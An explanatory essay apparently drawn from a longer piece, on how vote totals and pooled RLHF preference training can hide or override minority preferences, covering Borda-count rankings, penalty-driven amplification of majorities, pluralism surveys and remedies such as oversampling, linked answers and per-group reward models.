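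In real votes, not everybody turns up, so the result can vary from year to year. If each person in the office had a 50% chance of voting each winter, a minority of 49 out of 100 who preferred 18 degrees would win in nearly four winters out of ten, while a minority of 30 would almost never win. Changes in the result over the years could therefore reveal a minority of nearly half, but a minority of 30 would be hard to distinguish from a minority of one.

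### How estimates fill the gap

A vote total includes the minority's choices, but the bounds it puts on a small group's support usually run from 0 to 100%. An analyst who wants a single figure needs other data or assumptions.

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, 500 of them from a minority, and 60% of the town backs a plan. In fact, only 10% of the minority back it, compared with about 63% of everyone else. The analyst sees only the totals. Before seeing them, the analyst believes that the gap d between minority and majority support is probably small, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but has no view on how popular the plan is. By the accounting identity,

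minority support = 60% + 0.95·d

Every plausible value of d fits the total equally well, because a slightly different level of majority support can make up the difference. Seeing the total therefore doesn't change the analyst's belief about d. The resulting estimate of minority support is 60%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 79%, and it comes only from the town's total and the analyst's starting assumption. Somebody who had expected a gap of −50 points would have estimated 12.5% from the same total.

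Interviews with minority voters would help, though slowly. If one in ten of those interviewed backs the plan, ten interviews would be about as informative as the analyst's assumption, and the combined estimate would be roughly 35%. The estimate would fall to 20% after 40 interviews and 15% after 90.

Statisticians call this pull towards the overall pattern *shrinkage*. It is often a good idea, because many small samples look unusual only by chance, and shrinkage reduces the average error across groups. But it makes the estimates less accurate for groups that really are unusual, especially the smallest ones.

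Regression can also lose the preferences of small groups. In Kuriwaki and McCartan's North Carolina test, Black voters who lived in mixed precincts had too little effect on the estimate for Black voters. Giving the few Libertarians their own category changed that estimate drastically.

### When people adapt, keep quiet or leave

Asking people directly seems like the obvious solution, but losing can affect what they say, and sometimes what they want.

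The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Someone who wanted the office at 18 degrees might say, after ten years at 22, that 21 would be fine, and may mean it. Whether a machine should act on that answer or on the earlier wish is an ethical question, but acting on the earlier wish requires a record of it.

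Others keep their old preferences and hide them. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and argued that it helps explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Suppose all ten members of a club dislike its dress code. One will say so regardless. Two will speak up only if at least two others already have, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. Only one person objects, so the dress code looks popular. But if one of those two had needed only one other person to speak first, all ten would have ended up objecting, one after another. An observer could therefore hear one objection from one club and ten from another, even though the members of both have the same private opinion of the dress code.

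People may also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that those who care most about quality may be the first to leave a declining school or firm, which then loses its strongest critics. If 20 of the 49 who wanted the office cooler find jobs elsewhere, support for 22 degrees rises from 51% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

An anonymous survey would help when people hide their preferences, but not when they have left, because the researcher would have to find them first. It is hardest to detect that people have adapted their preferences to the outcome, because the researcher needs a record of what they wanted before the decision went against them.

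### A voting rule inside the reward model

Training a language model on pooled comparisons also amounts to holding a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the voting rule as the *Borda count*, which scores each option by how often it would beat the alternatives:

Borda count of A = average, over the alternatives B, of the share of people who pick A over B

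They proved that if developers fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks the responses in the order of their Borda counts. Fitting adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses by actual win rate, which is the Borda order. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe fitting one such reward to pooled comparisons as the standard approach.

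The Borda ranking matches the ranking by reward if everyone has the same preferences, but it can go wrong when preferences differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money.

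Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example. Everyone gives response 1 a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten people slightly prefer response 2 and give it a reward of 1, but the tenth finds it offensive and gives it −10. Response 2 has the lower average reward, at −0.1, but wins 56% of comparisons, so standard training ranks it higher.

If the developer could maximise average reward, an offended group making up about 4.5% of the population would be large enough to prevent this. With the Borda count, the group has to be about 20% of the population, so a group between those sizes loses however strongly its members object.

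Their other example concerns the length of summaries, with three equally common types of reader.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins, although only type C likes it best, and only slightly. Types A and C prefer it to a short one, and types B and C prefer it to a long one, so it beats both alternatives by a small margin. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

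The medium summary is a mistake if the aim is the highest average reward. But it gives every type a reward of 1, whereas a short or long summary gives two types nothing, so a developer who cared most about the worst-off reader would also choose it. The stronger objection is that standard training selects it by a rule that isn't designed to protect that reader, and the same rule selected the offensive response.

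The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types disagree about two responses, and the one with the higher average reward wins. Adding a third response that neither type likes best reverses the result. Shirali and colleagues also looked for similar effects in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using real answers to estimate each political group's rewards. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions.

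Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by answering dishonestly. Someone who knows their favourite response has one strong rival could mark that rival down in every comparison. The recorded preferences would then be less accurate, even if nobody was afraid to give their real opinion.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

The reward model only ranks and scores responses. The next stage of training can exaggerate the majority's lead. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse the usual method, which maximises reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For two responses that were equally likely at the start, the trained model's odds are

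odds of A over B = (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

| People who prefer A | Model gives A, if β = 0.1 | Model gives A, if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | practically always |

These are calculations for a perfectly trained model, not measurements. They imply that, as with the office thermostat, someone who sees only the model's answers could hardly tell a population split 80 to 20 from one split 99 to 1.

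Slocum and colleagues propose dividing the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that controls the variety of its answers. With the right setting, the model's odds of giving each answer match the population's split. In experiments with Mistral-7B, their method gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual approach, which makes the model's word choices more random. Quality still fell when answers were fully proportional, so they didn't recommend going that far. This may be because some disagreement is just error, which a majority vote helps to remove.

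### What researchers have measured

People can't vote for an answer that nobody offers, so some preferences are never recorded. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preference scores, so the people left out were a majority.

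When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, as a developer might before asking annotators to choose, the average chance that at least one expressed traditional values was 15%. No method of counting votes can recover a preference for an answer that annotators never saw. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and standard training methods then learned those preferences much better. The 15% and 60% figures are approximate because a language model judged which values each answer expressed, and its accuracy was 80% to 91% on answers the researchers had labelled.

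How developers handle disagreement among raters also affects how a model behaves. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven models. Training on every rating reduced toxicity scores by 0.242, training on the average rating by 0.229, training on the majority rating by 0.158, and training only on responses where all raters agreed by 0.039. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, so the advantage of using every rating over majority voting probably doesn't come just from having more data. But less toxic answers don't necessarily reflect minority preferences better. Men in the study rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a model that is stricter about toxicity may suit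 some groups better than others.

In a smaller study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They illustrate why more than one answer may be valid with the date of independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, formed in 1963. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each answer had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted by each person, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. The 79% figure shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that their reasons were cultural. Chua and colleagues trained no model,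 so they didn't measure what happens to the discarded answers in training.

The losses can also accumulate across topics. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Most people are probably in the minority on something. If 80% of people hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated matters, only about 11% hold it on all ten.

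### Combining a survey with the totals

The most established remedy is to interview some individuals and combine their answers with the totals for everyone. Suppose interviews with 40 minority voters in the town of 10,000 show that 10% back the plan, give or take 9 points. The accounting identity then implies that support among everyone else is between 62% and 63%, although nobody interviewed them.

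Greiner and Quinn (2010), in *Exit polling and racial bloc voting*, combined official vote totals with an exit poll of the 2008 election in Boston, conducted by 400 pollsters at 39 polling places. Their model treats the number of people of each race who chose each option as unknown. The official totals fix what these numbers must add up to, and the exit poll samples the voters. On a ballot measure about marijuana, combining the two sources allowed conclusions about Asian American voters that neither could support alone, and it distinguished Hispanic voters' preferences from white voters'. In simulations, the combination always did better than totals alone and usually did better than the survey alone, though it beat the survey less reliably when a group's behaviour varied strongly with its local share.

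Klima, Schlesinger and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Aggregate Data and Exit Polls for the Estimation of Voter Transitions*, developed a similar model for how voters move between parties from one election to the next.

The main cost is the fieldwork, and the survey introduces its own errors. Some people refuse to answer, and Kuriwaki and McCartan warn that samples and reported votes may be unrepresentative. People who hide their views from their neighbours may also hide them from a pollster. Those who take part also give up some of the privacy of a secret ballot.

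### Oversampling small groups

In a city of a million voters, 5% of them from a minority, a random survey of 1,000 voters would include about 50 from the minority. If half the minority held some view, the survey's estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Interviewing 500 minority voters and 500 others would reduce that margin to about 4 points. The researcher could still estimate the city's overall opinion by weighting each group by its share of voters, but the margin of error for that estimate would rise from about 3 points to about 4.

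A study of HIV treatment in Malawi shows how much this can help, though it concerns health rather than preferences. In *Strategies for monitoring and evaluation of resource-limited national antiretroviral therapy programs*, Haneuse, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues (2015) used records for 82,887 patients, only 2.9% of whom attended private clinics. They compared results from the complete records with what a researcher would have found from less data. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient died, stopped treatment or lost contact with the clinic within six months.

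| Data | Odds of a bad outcome at private clinics in 2005, relative to public ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All individual records | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Clinic totals only | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.19 |
| 5,000 records, chosen by outcome only | 0.39 | 0.13 to 1.14 |
| Totals plus 5,000 records, chosen by outcome and clinic type | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.50 |

The totals hid a large difference between the clinics. Choosing records by outcome gave an estimate close to the truth, but it was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the clinics did not differ. In the last design, private patients made up 31% of the sample, which included all 302 private patients who had a bad outcome.

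That design worked because the clinics had already recorded everything on paper. *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* notes that recontacting people can be difficult and that few may respond. Recontacting also places the burden and the privacy risk on the same small group each time. If a building has four tenants and a report shows that all of them opposed the landlord's plan, the landlord knows how each one answered. Tenants who expect this may not answer honestly, which brings back the problem Kuran described.

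### Linking answers from the same person

From anonymous comparisons, we can't reliably tell even which of two responses has the higher average reward. It already helps to keep a code that shows which answers came from the same person, without recording a name. Shirali and colleagues used such links to correct DPO, and tested the correction on simulated people whose preferences had two peaks with a less popular middle between them. Standard DPO favoured the middle, while the corrected version favoured the peaks.

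Zhang and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. It includes many conversations per annotator, so researchers can compare the same person's preferences on different questions. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can also compare different people's preferences on the same question.

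Linked answers are easy to collect, since a developer often only has to keep the codes. But a long list of answers can identify someone without a name. Fourteen yes-or-no questions have 16,384 possible combinations of answers, more than one for each voter in the town of 10,000. Linked answers also can't correct for people who give the same false answer every time. As Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a developer should check whether the answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

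### Learning separate preferences for each group

When each rater's answers are linked, or the raters' groups are known, a developer can train several reward models instead of one. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this on 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One shared model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, worse than a coin toss. Separate models for three automatically detected clusters predicted 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They describe two of the groups as minorities, but all three had 20 members, so the experiment shows the harm of mixing conflicting preferences but doesn't test the effect of being outnumbered.

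Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) also sort people into clusters, then learn how much weight each cluster gives to each of several values. They have tested the method only in synthetic environments, and it needs labelled comparisons from every person. It looks for clusters that represent people accurately and differ clearly from each other. They average accuracy over everyone, which can hide a small group. If three people in 100 disagree with their cluster on half of all comparisons and everyone else agrees completely, the score is still 98.5%.

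Small groups also provide little data to train on. One proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. But *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that this works poorly when that group is rare in the data, because the developer is optimising for preferences that the reward model has barely learned. It suggests using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. This is a form of shrinkage, so it should work best for minorities that resemble the majority in most ways.

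Preferences also vary within groups. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from separate demographic groups and found that the models' behaviour differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points, but agreement within each group was low. A model trained on conservatives' ratings, for instance, may still suit many conservatives badly. Using it also requires knowing or guessing that a user is conservative, and some users would rather keep that private.

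### Outvoted or unrecorded

When people with different preferences must share one outcome, somebody has to lose. An office with one thermostat can't be at 18 and 22 degrees at once, and a minority that loses a fair vote hasn't necessarily suffered an injustice. This defense of aggregation is weaker for a chatbot, which can write a short summary for one reader and a long one for another. Even for chatbots, Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better when truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

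The reply also justifies outvoting a minority, but not failing to record what the minority wanted. If the office knows that 49 people wanted 18 degrees, it can buy fans, put the coolest desks in one corner or vote again when people leave. If it knows only that the thermostat is set to 22, it has no reason to do any of this.

A developer's obligations to the minority also depend on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence that the designers lack, or have authority over the result. If annotators supply evidence, discarding the losing answers wastes some of it. If they have authority, as voters do, outvoting a minority can be legitimate, but only if that minority had a chance to vote. Even in a representative pool, a group that makes up 5% of the population would get 5% of the votes and could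 lose every time, so some people think small groups should have more influence than their numbers would give them.

Recording a minority doesn't always require giving up privacy. A secret ballot with a published result of 51 to 49 shows how many people lost, but not who they were. It can't show whether the same 49 people lose every vote, because that would require linking each person's ballots across votes.
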